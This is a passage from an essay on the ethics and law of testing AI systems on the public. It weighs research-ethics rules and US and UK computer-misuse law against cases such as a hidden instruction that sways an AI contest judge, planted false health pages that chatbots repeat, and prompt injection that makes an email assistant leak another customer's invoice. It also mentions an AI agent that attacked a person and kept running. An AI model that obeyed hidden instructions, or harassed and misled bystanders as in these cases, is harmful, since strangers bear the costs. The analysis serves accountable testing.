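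A hidden instruction in a story contest falls within that exception, and the other reasons don't help the tester much either. The instruction doesn't improve the story, so preventing it levels nothing down. The AI judge may well have had unfair preferences already, but the instruction leaves them in place and adds an advantage for whoever knows the trick. A tester who has seen the instruction work on a copy can't appeal to uncertainty, because they know it is likely to hurt somebody, and one who hasn't tried it on a copy should do that first.

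Now suppose a contestant suspects that the judge likes short sentences and enters a story full of them. This is also an experiment by a competitor, and it could also cost the tenth-placed writer $1,000. But Robertson's reasons still apply, because the rules allow short sentences and anyone else could have used them. So a tester may compete and experiment at the same time, as long as the method would be fair without the experiment.

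Competing gives a tester a reason to choose the design that wins over the one that does no damage, which makes "I was only testing" harder to believe. Market researchers face a similar problem when companies send people posing as customers to their rivals' shops. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* cites British guidelines under which such a visit must not harm the rival's staff or business. That rule would be too strict for a contest as a whole, because every good entry disadvantages someone, but it seems about right for the experimental part of an entry.

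Some attacks don't look like competition. Robertson contrasts Adam's course with poisoning Bert, which would make Bert do worse instead of making Adam do better. If the Brazilian lawyers meant their hidden text for the other side's AI, their attempt was closer to poisoning.

### A false health claim in numbers

Suppose a tester posts a false claim about a home remedy for headaches to see whether chatbots repeat it. They do, and 10,000 people read the claim before the tester takes the page down. One in a hundred acts on it. Each of those 100 people wastes an hour and runs a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, perhaps because they put off seeing a doctor. The expected harm is 100 wasted hours and 0.001 cases of serious harm. If a thousand testers each did something equally risky, we would expect about one person to be seriously harmed.

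On the benefit side, suppose there is a 25% chance that the result persuades the provider to fix a weakness that would otherwise waste 1,000 hours of users' time and cause 0.01 cases of serious harm. The expected benefit is then 250 hours saved and 0.0025 cases prevented. A total-benefit test compares this with the harm expected from the experiment, and the experiment passes easily. The benefit is larger in both hours and cases, so we don't have to decide how many wasted hours are as bad as one case of serious harm.

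A per-person limit can give the opposite answer. Suppose nobody may face more than a one in a million chance of serious harm without consenting. The 100 readers who act on the claim each face a one in 100,000 chance, ten times the limit. Averaging over all 10,000 readers gives a risk of only one in 10 million each, which would be fair if every reader were equally likely to act. But people with bad headaches are much more likely to try the remedy, and the tester can predict this, so the average understates their risk.

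A fairness test depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Several speakers at the OHRP workshop raised this issue. David Resnik, a bioethicist, asked whether the risks of a study fall disproportionately on one group, and Herington asked whether benefits have to outweigh risks for each person or only in total. A modest version of the test would require the people at risk to belong to the group that stands to gain. The headache experiment passes this version because its readers use chatbots and would benefit from the fix.

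Which test the experiment fails depends on the details. In all three versions below, 1% of readers act and lose an hour each, and the expected benefit is 250 hours saved and 0.0025 cases of serious harm prevented.

| Version | Expected cost | Total benefit | Limit of one in a million for those who act | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache remedy, 10,000 readers, 1 in 100,000 risk to those who act | 100 hours, 0.001 cases | Pass | Fail | Pass |
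| Milder claim, 1 million readers, 1 in 10 million risk | 10,000 hours, 0.001 cases | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Milder claim aimed at 10,000 people with a rare illness, in a language the fix won't cover, 1 in 10 million risk | 100 hours, 0.00001 cases | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Testers are most likely to miss the middle row. The risk to each person there is negligible, but the experiment wastes more than a year of people's time in total. A limit on the risk to each person doesn't rule this out, because that risk stays the same however many people the page reaches. A tester who can't control how far a page spreads can't know in advance which row the experiment will end up in.

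It is better to require an experiment to pass all of these tests than to choose between them. Recommendations in 2020 for trials that would infect volunteers with the coronavirus similarly required researchers to minimize the risk to outsiders, keep it reasonable for the value of the research, and keep it below an upper limit. Even a large benefit to other people could not justify exceeding that limit. The headache experiment would fail under this approach, and I think most people who tried the remedy would agree that it should.

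### The harm of leaving flaws alone

Refusing to test can also harm people. Eyal writes of an "invisible graveyard" of patients who die because ethics reviews delay a treatment. Nobody counts them, and some face greater risks from the delay than any participant would have faced in the study. Similarly, Herington argues that canceling a study may only move the risk from the people it would have endangered to the people who have the disease. Likewise, if a chatbot passes on dangerous advice and nobody tests for it, the decision not to test leaves its users at risk.

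This argument defeats the idea that doing nothing is always safe. Steel compares communities that can't properly consent with an unconscious patient who has a suspicious lump and no known relatives. Doctors should wait a while in case he wakes up or someone turns up to speak for him, but waiting until he dies would not respect him. The comparison only partly fits a tester, because the doctors would be operating for the patient's own good, while the tester puts one person at risk mainly for the sake of others.

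The argument also justifies too much if a tester only has to say that there might be a flaw, since that is always possible. Before relying on it, a tester should be able to show evidence that the live test will reveal something a contained test wouldn't. In the headache example, suppose that an experiment on a private copy has a 20% chance of prompting the same fix. The live test then adds only five percentage points, which would prevent an expected 50 hours of headache and 0.0005 cases of serious harm, but it would cause twice as much of each. The live test therefore looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but not compared with testing a private copy.

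The tester also has to show that somebody will act on the result. This was part of the reason the Zika trial didn't go ahead. The companies developing vaccines weren't going to wait for its findings, so the expert group doubted that its value could justify the risk. Many AI tests have the same problem. People have known since at least 2023 that hidden text can sway a chatbot, and one more rigged contest entry is unlikely to change what any provider does. A tester has a much better case with a specific new weakness to test and a plan for telling the people who can fix it.

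Repeating a test harms more people, even though the provider can fix the weakness only once. If ten people independently run the headache experiment, the public loses 1,000 hours and suffers 0.01 cases of serious harm, which is as much as the fix could ever save. Yet each of the ten could honestly report that their experiment passed the total-benefit test. Anyone planning such a test should find out whether someone has already done it, and should publish the result so that others don't have to repeat it.

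A tester has a stronger case for planting a false page if people are already exploiting the flaw, as Germain's source told him they were, because one more page adds little to the existing harm. But the tester may then be able to study the pages other people have planted instead. That would often give better evidence of what real manipulators do, and it would not expose anyone to new falsehoods.

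## What do research ethics rules require, and whom do they leave out?

Researchers at American universities usually have to show their plans to an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), before they begin a study of people. The board's main duty is to the people in the study. They usually don't include a writer who loses a prize because of a hidden instruction or a patient whose chatbot repeats an invented diagnosis.

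### Who counts as a human subject?

The Common Rule, which dates from 1991, is the main set of US research ethics rules. It governs research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It builds on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles, including respect for people's own choices.

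The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The researcher may interact with the person or intervene in their life and study the results, or may use private information that identifies them. Interaction includes any communication, and intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for the research.

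Many people affected by AI tests aren't research subjects, because the definition covers only people "about whom" the researcher obtains information. A tester who hides an instruction in a story learns about the AI judge, not the writer in tenth place, so that writer isn't a subject. Osmanovic Thunström could read the chatbots' answers about bixonimania without learning anything about the patients who received similar ones. The people whom AI Village's agents emailed are closer to being subjects, because the agents communicated with them and the project counted their replies, though whether the project was research in this sense is debatable. A programmer who lost a minute to an email may therefore have a better claim to be a subject than a writer who lost $1,000.

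The same thing happens outside computing. At OHRP's 2021 workshop, Daniel Nelson described scientists who put air monitors on tractors to measure what farmers breathe but collected no information about the drivers. He also described students who planned to pose as customers to find out whether pharmacists discriminate. A reviewer pointed out that many pharmacies have a button under the counter that calls the police. Nelson thought that more than half of his examples would fall outside the definition of human subjects research, and that perhaps most of the others would qualify for exemptions.

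The rules do mention other people in a few places. Boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and must consider the fetus when a pregnant woman takes part. But Steel notes that US standards set no specific limit on the risk to people outside a study and do not require researchers to get those people's consent.

### Advice on protecting everyone else

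In March 2022 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS on these rules, recommended that boards also consider harm to people who are not research subjects. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP acknowledges that boards have no clear legal mandate to do this, but says many already do. It also notes that the US government has compensated non-subjects for research harm before. From 1975 the government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because government researchers in Tuskegee left the men in their study untreated.

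SACHRP wanted boards to identify risks to people outside a study and try to reduce them, especially where those people wouldn't know about the risk and couldn't protect themselves. It also wanted to limit this review, partly because researchers already complain that boards interfere too much. It said boards should review only risks greater than those of daily life, and should weigh how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is and how directly it follows from the research, which SACHRP calls causal proximity. For example, a board should consider the risk that a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative, but not the risk that the relative then reacts badly to an unusual treatment, which is too remote from the research.

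These limits would leave most unwanted emails from AI agents unreviewed, which seems right for a single email but less so when a thousand testers write to the same person. It is harder to say whether a false health page would need review. The bixonimania team wanted to see whether chatbots would repeat its claim, so a patient reading that claim is a fairly direct result of the experiment. But the patient is seriously harmed only by acting on it. A board that treated the patient's decision as a separate event would be ignoring the main danger of medical misinformation, which nearly always does harm through someone's decision.

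An earlier proposal would have given the job to the organizations that pay for research. It grew out of the plan to infect volunteers with Zika virus, which an expert panel advised against. The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), shows why outsiders would have been hard to protect. Researchers had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, while most studies of this kind confine volunteers for no more than ten days. One option, enrolling only women, would have put the risk of an affected pregnancy on people who had agreed to it, instead of on the partners of male volunteers. But the panel wasn't sure that a study with such precautions could answer its scientific questions.

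Members of that panel then wrote a commentary in *Science*. *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) called for a new kind of review for two sorts of study that existing oversight handles poorly.

UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* describes a plan in which funding agencies would watch for proposals that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and for those that carry contentious risks and whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. A small group drawn from a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians and patient representatives would then review the proposal and publish its opinion. Shah explained that under the existing system "no one is on the hook" for bystanders.

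Other AI testers could learn from a published opinion. But the plan works only when a study has a funder that can withhold money, and an AI agent with an email account costs so little to run that its owner may never need outside funding.

### Should ethics boards take on the job?

Jonathan Kimmelman, a medical ethicist who served on the Zika panel, thinks ethics boards should protect bystanders because no other established body can. He told the OHRP workshop that medicine depends on patients trusting research, and that careless treatment of bystanders could damage that trust. He proposes a limited role, in which a board would ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether somebody else is already managing that risk effectively. If nobody is, the board would assess the researchers' plan and have them revise it. It could require them to warn a community, ask bystanders for consent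 as if they were subjects, or record any harm.

In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), Daniel Hausman had agreed that bystanders need protection but argued against giving boards this duty. He thought that how much risk the public should bear is a policy question, and that boards neither make policy nor have a formal way to coordinate their decisions. One university's board could approve a false health page that another's would refuse, though the same people might read it in either case.

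Hausman also worried that a board with two groups to protect would protect its subjects less well. He thought outsiders need a different standard, because they haven't consented and usually get nothing in return, but that board members would probably apply the one they already know. These are reasons for training and clear guidance, but they don't show that a board should ignore a danger it has noticed. In Hausman's own example, a board at the University of Wisconsin had to decide whether surgeons could give a dying patient a monkey's liver, even though the transplant might introduce a new disease into humans. The board confined itself to the patient's interests only once it knew that others had been alerted to the wider danger.

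His objection about coverage is much harder to answer. Research on plants or nanotechnology can endanger the public without having any human subjects, so a board that reviews only research on people will never see it. Much AI testing falls outside review for the same reason. Kimmelman's questions would have been worth asking about a hidden instruction in a story contest, but a tester studying only the AI judge has no obvious reason to send a board the plan.

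By the time of the workshop, Hausman still suspected boards would do the job badly, but he also asked what other institution could do it. David Resnik warned that if boards declined, universities' lawyers and risk managers would take over and might block important research to protect their employers. The government has since reduced its capacity to settle the question. HHS ended SACHRP in March 2025, and the advocacy group Public Citizen reports that OHRP fell to about 10 staff that spring, from about 40 at full strength.

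### Rules written for computing

Computer scientists have their own guidance, which covers bystanders more fully. The Menlo Report, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It recommends that researchers identify everyone with a stake in a study, including network owners, ordinary users and society at large, and respect affected people who are not the target of the research. It also recommends that they plan how to limit any harm that occurs. Under this approach, researchers would consider the writer in tenth place from the beginning, even if they were not studying writers. But the report is only guidance, and researchers have to follow it only if a funder, university or publisher requires it.

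The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, similarly directs computing professionals to avoid harm, consider everyone a decision might affect, and undo or reduce harm they didn't intend. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun would have done badly by that standard, since the agent was still running about a week after it attacked Scott Shambaugh.

The ACM code also says that professionals should use other people's systems only when they have authorization or when the public good compels it. Public access alone doesn't imply permission. The exception for the public good is narrow because it requires a compelling belief, but the person who holds that belief is also the one who wants to run the test. Many AI tests don't need the exception. Anyone may enter the story contest, for example, so the tester isn't using the AI judge without authorization,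 and the relevant duty is to avoid harm.

Conferences have more power over academics because academics need to publish. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, asks authors who experiment on people to say whether an ethics board reviewed the work. In recent calls for papers, it has also asked them to explain how they treated others the experiment might have affected. Since 2025, USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required authors to discuss ethics in every paper, including the harm that could come from doing or publishing the work.

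Machine learning conferences have tended to focus on participants and on what might happen once a technology is in use. ICML asks authors for a statement on their work's broader impact. The NeurIPS code of ethics tells researchers to follow their institution's procedures when a technical system interacts with human participants. If their institution has none, they can arrange an informal review, for example by their peers. That is sensible for researchers without a review board, but the code still refers to participants, and a tester may not think of a stranger at the other end of an email as one.

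All these conferences also receive the paper after the experiment is over, when the bystanders have already been harmed. They can refuse to publish it, which may deter the next researcher.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could sneak a security flaw into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. They looked for small bugs and wrote patches that fixed them but introduced a more serious weakness. Their paper describes three such patches, each changing fewer than five lines. They sent the patches under false names to the volunteers and professionals who maintain Linux. If a maintainer approved one by email, the researchers planned to point out the flaw at once and supply a correct patch, so the bad code would never reach users.

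This protected Linux users fairly well but did much less for the maintainers. The researchers later acknowledged that they had wasted the maintainers' time and said they had found no better way to run the study. They had not consulted their ethics board beforehand because they did not think they were studying people. They consulted the board only after others objected to the paper's abstract, and it determined that the work was not human research.

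The board's reasoning is understandable, since the researchers said they were studying how patches are accepted, not how individuals behave, and they collected no personal information. But accepting patches consists largely of people reading emails and deciding whom to trust. The researchers communicated with those people, deceived them and analyzed their responses, which comes close to the Common Rule's description of interaction. Even if the board was right about the definition, its decision left nobody responsible for asking whether the maintainers should bear the burden of the research.

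The burden turned out to be much larger than reading three short emails. In April 2021 maintainers became suspicious of new patches from another Minnesota researcher, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. Volunteers then reviewed 435 earlier contributions from the university and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Most of the others had already been fixed or replaced. If each check took 15 minutes, the review took about 109 hours. The review also put honest contributors under suspicion because of where they worked.

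Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew the paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. The symposium's reviewers had missed the problem too, or had not thought it serious enough to reject the paper. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that maintainers had rejected or ignored the flawed patches, so the study was weaker evidence of a vulnerability than Wu and Lu had suggested. Wu and Lu could have asked the project's leaders for permission and kept the details from the maintainers reviewing the patches. Those maintainers would still have been deceived, but somebody they trusted would have known about the test and could have stopped it.

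### AI-written arguments on Reddit

The University of Zurich's ethics committee saw more clearly who was at risk, but had no power to protect them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the university used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI would be in a real debate. The AI tailored some comments to a user's likely age, sex, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

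The forum forbade undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers' accounts posed as people, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told one model that the users had given informed consent. They said they checked each comment for harmful content before posting it.

When the committee reviewed the plan in 2024, it called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This was good advice, but it was not binding, and the researchers did not fully comply with the rules. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from general arguments to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

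The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it was over, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds at three to six times the human rate. The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important. After the complaints, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university formally warned the lead researcher and announced stricter reviews.

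Under the US definition, the users who received replies would almost certainly be human subjects, since the researchers communicated with them and recorded whether they changed their minds. Other readers would not be, though they saw the same invented life stories and might have believed them. The moderators also had to deal with a forum whose members could no longer be sure they had been arguing with people. Following the committee's advice about the platform's rules would have helped these groups indirectly, but asking the moderators first would have helped them more.

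The moderators pointed out that the researchers could have studied persuasion without posting on the forum. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were by having them answer copies of posts from the same forum and asking people outside it to judge the replies. Although this method gives weaker evidence of what changes a person's mind in a debate they care about, it would still have let the researchers compare different kinds of argument without anyone confiding in a fictitious rape survivor.

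### Leaving nobody worse off

An older study experimented on the public with much more restraint. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm to learn how many people buy things from spam. Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. It was already sending enormous amounts of spam, and the researchers joined it as one of the relays that passed instructions to the infected machines. They changed the links in some messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless imitation of the criminals' website.

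Over 26 days, the machines sent nearly 350 million emails advertising the imitation pharmacy, and 28 people tried to buy something. The site returned an error before anyone could enter a credit card number. The researchers reasoned that without the study, the same machines would have sent the same people as much spam through other relays, so the study added no spam and made some of it safer.

The recipients hadn't consented, and a customer who wanted the pills may have been disappointed. But the rule that no user should end up worse off than without the study is demanding, and testers can check a plan against it before they start. AI Village's emails would fail, because nobody would have sent them otherwise. The invented disease and the Linux patches would fail too, even though the Linux researchers meant to fix three real bugs. A study would have a better chance of passing if researchers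 found a page someone else had planted to mislead chatbots and, with the site owner's help, replaced the false claim with a correction.

The rule is easiest to follow where somebody is already causing harm that the researchers can reduce. It is harder to follow when a tester is looking for a new weakness, because there may be no existing harm to reduce. That tester would need a contained test or people who agree to take part.

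### People with no board

These cases all involved academics, who can lose their jobs, reputations and publications. Most other testers face no outside ethics review. The Common Rule covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities voluntarily send their other studies on people to the same review boards, but a company or a hobbyist doesn't need to have one.

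Journalists are also partly exempt. Under the HHS text, journalism is not research when it focuses directly on the specific individuals about whom the reporter collects information. Germain's hot-dog article was a test of chatbots, so it doesn't fit that description neatly, but this would matter only if a federal agency were supporting or regulating his work. A newspaper's editors may refuse to run an experiment that deceives readers, but they are judging their own organization's story, and the people affected have no say in the decision.

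Companies can experiment on far more people than any university. In 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether other people's moods affected the users' own. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and write the paper, but Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. An AI company can similarly change a chatbot's behavior for some of its customers. It may have careful internal reviewers, but they work for the company that wants to run the experiment.

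Hobbyists face even less oversight. The ACM addresses its code of ethics to anyone who uses computing in a way that affects others, but it can discipline only its members. Conferences and funders can't enforce ethics rules on someone who doesn't plan to publish and pays for their own AI agent. The owner of the AI agent MJ Rathbun called it a social experiment, and as far as anyone knows, nobody else reviewed the plan before the agent began sending code to strangers.

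## What does computer misuse law allow?

A hobbyist doesn't need an ethics board's approval to test an AI system, but the test can still break the law. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It mainly protects computers and the people who run them, so it may not cover a test that costs a stranger $1,000, and a test can be legally risky even if it hurts nobody.

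### What the US act prohibits

The broadest offense in the act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information from it. The offense covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. The penalty is heavier for someone who accesses a computer in either way with intent to defraud and gets something of value.

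The act also punishes damage, which it defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Two of the damage offenses require unauthorized access, but a third requires only that someone send "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization.

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue within two years, whether or not they own the computer. But they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a single year, counting all the victims together. Loss means reasonable costs, such as those of investigating the incident and restoring data, and money lost because a service was interrupted. If the $5,000 loss is the only basis for the suit, the victim can recover only economic damages, so a person like Rob Pike could not recover damages for anger.

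In the story contest, the second judging costs the organizer $1,000 and the writer in tenth place loses a $1,000 prize. Even if a court counted both, the total would be well under the $5,000 threshold. The moderator who cleaned up the German wiki spent tens of hours on it. Forty hours at $50 an hour would come to $2,000, and a volunteer might have trouble persuading a court that unpaid time counts as a cost at all. A company that hires outside specialists can spend more than $5,000 in a day or two. Victims who pay professionals are therefore more likely to meet the threshold than those who do the work themselves.

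Victims can also sue without meeting the $5,000 threshold if the violation affected, or could have affected, somebody's medical diagnosis or care. A patient misled by a false health page might meet this condition, but would still have to show a violation. Osmanovic Thunström's team misused a blogging site and a preprint server when it posted about bixonimania, but it didn't break into them, because both exist for people to post things on.

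### Breaking a website's rules

AI companies' terms often forbid independent testing, so a tester needs to know whether breaking those terms is a crime. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists at Northeastern University, faced the same question when they planned to test whether hiring websites' algorithms ranked job seekers differently by race or gender. They planned to create profiles for invented job seekers, post invented jobs, and see where the algorithm placed each profile. This would break rules against fake accounts or false information on the sites they were considering, which included LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor.

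In 2016 the researchers and several others sued the government before running the study. The government argued that they faced no credible threat of prosecution, although the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts, with trivial harm, was not "impossible". In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not make it a crime merely to break the terms of service of a consumer website. It then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the Constitution protected the research.

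Under the plan, a real job seeker might have spent an evening applying for a job that didn't exist, or a recruiter might have written to an invented candidate. To prevent this, the researchers intended to state in every posting and profile that the job or person was not real. They also planned to compare the invented candidates in the rankings for invented jobs, so that the comparison itself would not push a real applicant down a real employer's list. Entering a story outside the prize pool is much the same precaution.

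The precautions were good, but the holding concerns terms of service, so it would equally cover researchers who left the labels off and let hundreds of people apply. The labels might also work less well today. A ranking program that looks only at job titles and years of experience will ignore a sentence saying the candidate is invented, but a language model may rank the candidate last because of it. A tester could then be measuring the effect of the label instead of race or gender, and would have to put the same label on every profile and hope it didn't outweigh the other differences.

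*Sandvig* is also a single trial court's ruling. ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* (2020), a law firm's note on the case, points out that it does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of whether terms of service might still count in a civil case, and whether a company could withdraw a person's permission just by sending a letter telling them to stop.

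The Supreme Court addressed part of this the following year. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login to a law enforcement database and used it to look up a license plate for money. The justices ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to look up plates in some circumstances, even though his reason this time was improper. In ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the law professor Orin Kerr describes the resulting test as one of gates, where a person violates the act only by getting past a gate that is down.

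Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that permission always depends on circumstances. If a landowner lets someone in for one purpose, that person trespasses by entering for another, and Thomas saw no reason to treat computers differently. On that view, an AI company could make testing its chatbot a crime by allowing people to use it for any purpose except testing. Under the majority's reading it could not, because a ban on testing limits the purpose of use, like the rule Van Buren broke.

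In a footnote, however, the majority declined to say whether only technology can put part of a computer off limits or whether a contract can too. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the example of an office worker who plays solitaire. If the employer's policy says that computers are for business only, playing is not a crime. If the policy bans employees from ever opening the games folder, opening it might be, even if the folder has no password. The Congressional Research Service thinks, though, that much of the opinion supports requiring some kind of hacking. A tester can be fairly confident that using an ordinary account in a forbidden way doesn't break this law, but should be much less confident about returning after the provider has banned them.

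### Can words break into a computer?

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot on their own account sends it text, which is what the account is for, and reads the reply. The provider may not have wanted the chatbot to give that reply, but the model generated it on the spot, so it is hard to see how it could have come from a closed area of the computer. Under Kerr's test, the access was authorized.

A provider could answer that its safety filter is a gate and the tester got around it, but the cases concern files, folders, databases and accounts, each of which a person is or isn't allowed to open. A filter that blocks one chemistry question and lets the next through doesn't divide up the computer in that way, because it is meant to control what the model produces. This objection doesn't depend on how well the filter works, since even a weak barrier can show that people should keep out.

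The legal position changes when the AI has tools. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming mail, and a tester sends it a message with hidden text that gets it to reply with another customer's invoice. The tester now has information from an account that was closed to them. A defense lawyer might compare this to persuading a clerk to read out a file over the phone, which may be fraud but isn't breaking in. A prosecutor could reply that the assistant is software, so the tester has used a computer to retrieve the invoice, like someone who types a database command into a website's search box.

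In an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned against taking that comparison too far. A database can keep commands separate from the data it handles, and the attack works when a programmer has failed to keep them separate. Current language models have no such firm boundary, so it is harder to say which gate the words got past. Even so, the prosecutor has the better argument about the invoice, because the tester ends up with the kind of information the act protects.

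In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Kendra Albert examined several attacks on AI systems, including copying a model by querying it and poisoning its training data. They found that the same attack might be illegal in one part of the country and legal in another, because courts disagreed about how to read the act. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading in Van Buren's case. Three of them returned to the subject in 2024, focusing on prompt injection.

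Companies have already sued under the act over prompts typed into a chatbot. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the chatbot's system prompt, and that someone at Pathway had logged in with another clinician's identification number. The second allegation, if true, fits the act more easily, because a login is an ordinary barrier to access.

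The hidden instruction in the story contest fits the access offenses badly, because the organizer invited entries and meant the AI to read them, and the tester never opens the file that holds the scores. A prosecutor might do better with the damage offense that requires no access. The story is "information" that the tester sent, and a rigged score could count as data whose integrity has been impaired. But a court could just as well decide that the data is intact and the AI made a bad judgment, as human contest judges do. It would be odd if the legality of cheating in a contest depended on which description a court preferred.

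### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice adopted a new policy on charging cases under the act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* described it as the first to direct prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The announcement is now archived, but the policy itself, *9-48.000*, was still in the department's manual in May 2026, with no revision marked since 2022.

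Under the policy, good-faith research means accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The tester must use the results primarily to make that kind of machine or service, or its users, safer. The work must also be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This requirement protects bystanders as well as the computer's owner, which is unusual in this area of law.

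The word "designed" makes the tester's plan matter as well as the outcome, so a careful test that goes wrong could still qualify, and a careless one that happened to hurt nobody might not. Wilson and Mislove's labeled postings would do well by this standard. An ordinary entry in the story contest would do badly, because it puts another writer's prize at risk, and a tester who also wants the prize isn't entering solely to find a flaw. Failing the standard would not by itself make the entry a crime, but if it were one, prosecutors would have one less reason to leave the tester alone.

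The policy applies less clearly to AI testing when the flaw isn't about security. An email assistant that hidden text can trick into leaking a customer's messages plainly has a security flaw. A chatbot that gives worse career advice to women has a serious fault, but exploiting it wouldn't require breaking into anything. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and, without it, has written a private version of the policy for companies to adopt.

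Testers of bias may not need the good-faith provision, though. Another part of the policy rules out charges based only on breaking the terms of a website open to the public, and gives fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. So someone who opens an ordinary account and asks a chatbot about careers, once as a man and once as a woman, should be safe from such charges whether or not bias is a security flaw. The protection ends if the tester gets into someone else's account. It can also end if the company sends a clear written demand to stop, because the department treats anyone who has received and understood one as having no permission from then on.

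The policy does not give testers immunity. It states that nobody can rely on it to create an enforceable right, so if prosecutors charged a tester anyway, the tester could not get the case dismissed by citing it. A later administration could also withdraw the policy and use the act against tests that people are running now, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. State prosecutors have their own hacking laws, and the policy does not stop companies from suing. The judge in *Sandvig* quoted the Supreme Court's remark that the Constitution "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige" in refusing to treat earlier assurances of this kind as enough.

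### The copyright exemption

Testers can also violate copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, grants exemptions. One covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department took its definition of such research from the Register's 2021 recommendations.

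In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for a further exemption from the copyright law to cover tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful output. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) lists among its supporters Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section, whose prosecutors enforce the hacking law.

The Librarian refused the exemption that October, on the Register's advice. The Register accepted that the research was important but concluded that Section 1201 was not the obstacle. The researchers' main complaint was that companies could suspend their accounts, and an exemption from a law about digital locks would not restore those accounts. She also doubted that some of the techniques they described, such as writing a clever prompt, involved getting around a lock at all, and that doubt may help most people who test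 chatbots more than the exemption would have.

The current exemptions last until October 2027. In the previous round, the Copyright Office asked for petitions in June 2023, about 16 months before the decision. On the same timetable, the next round would have opened in mid-2026. Klyman and colleagues point out that even if a petition succeeded, researchers could still be liable under the CFAA.

Klyman and colleagues want Congress to go further and include AI platforms in a proposed law that would protect research on social media. They respond to the worry that more testing would bring more risk by saying that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". That is nearly true when a person types prompts at home, but not when a test involves a false health page or an agent with an email account, and a law written on that assumption could protect those experiments too. They also say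 that a safe harbor should cover only research that follows strict rules, so much would depend on whether those rules mentioned anyone besides the company and its users.

### Britain, Belgium and Portugal

British law is stricter than American law in that it has no general defense for testers with good motives. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access that they know is unauthorized. They can be guilty without gaining access, obtaining anything or doing damage. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about whether the act will do so.

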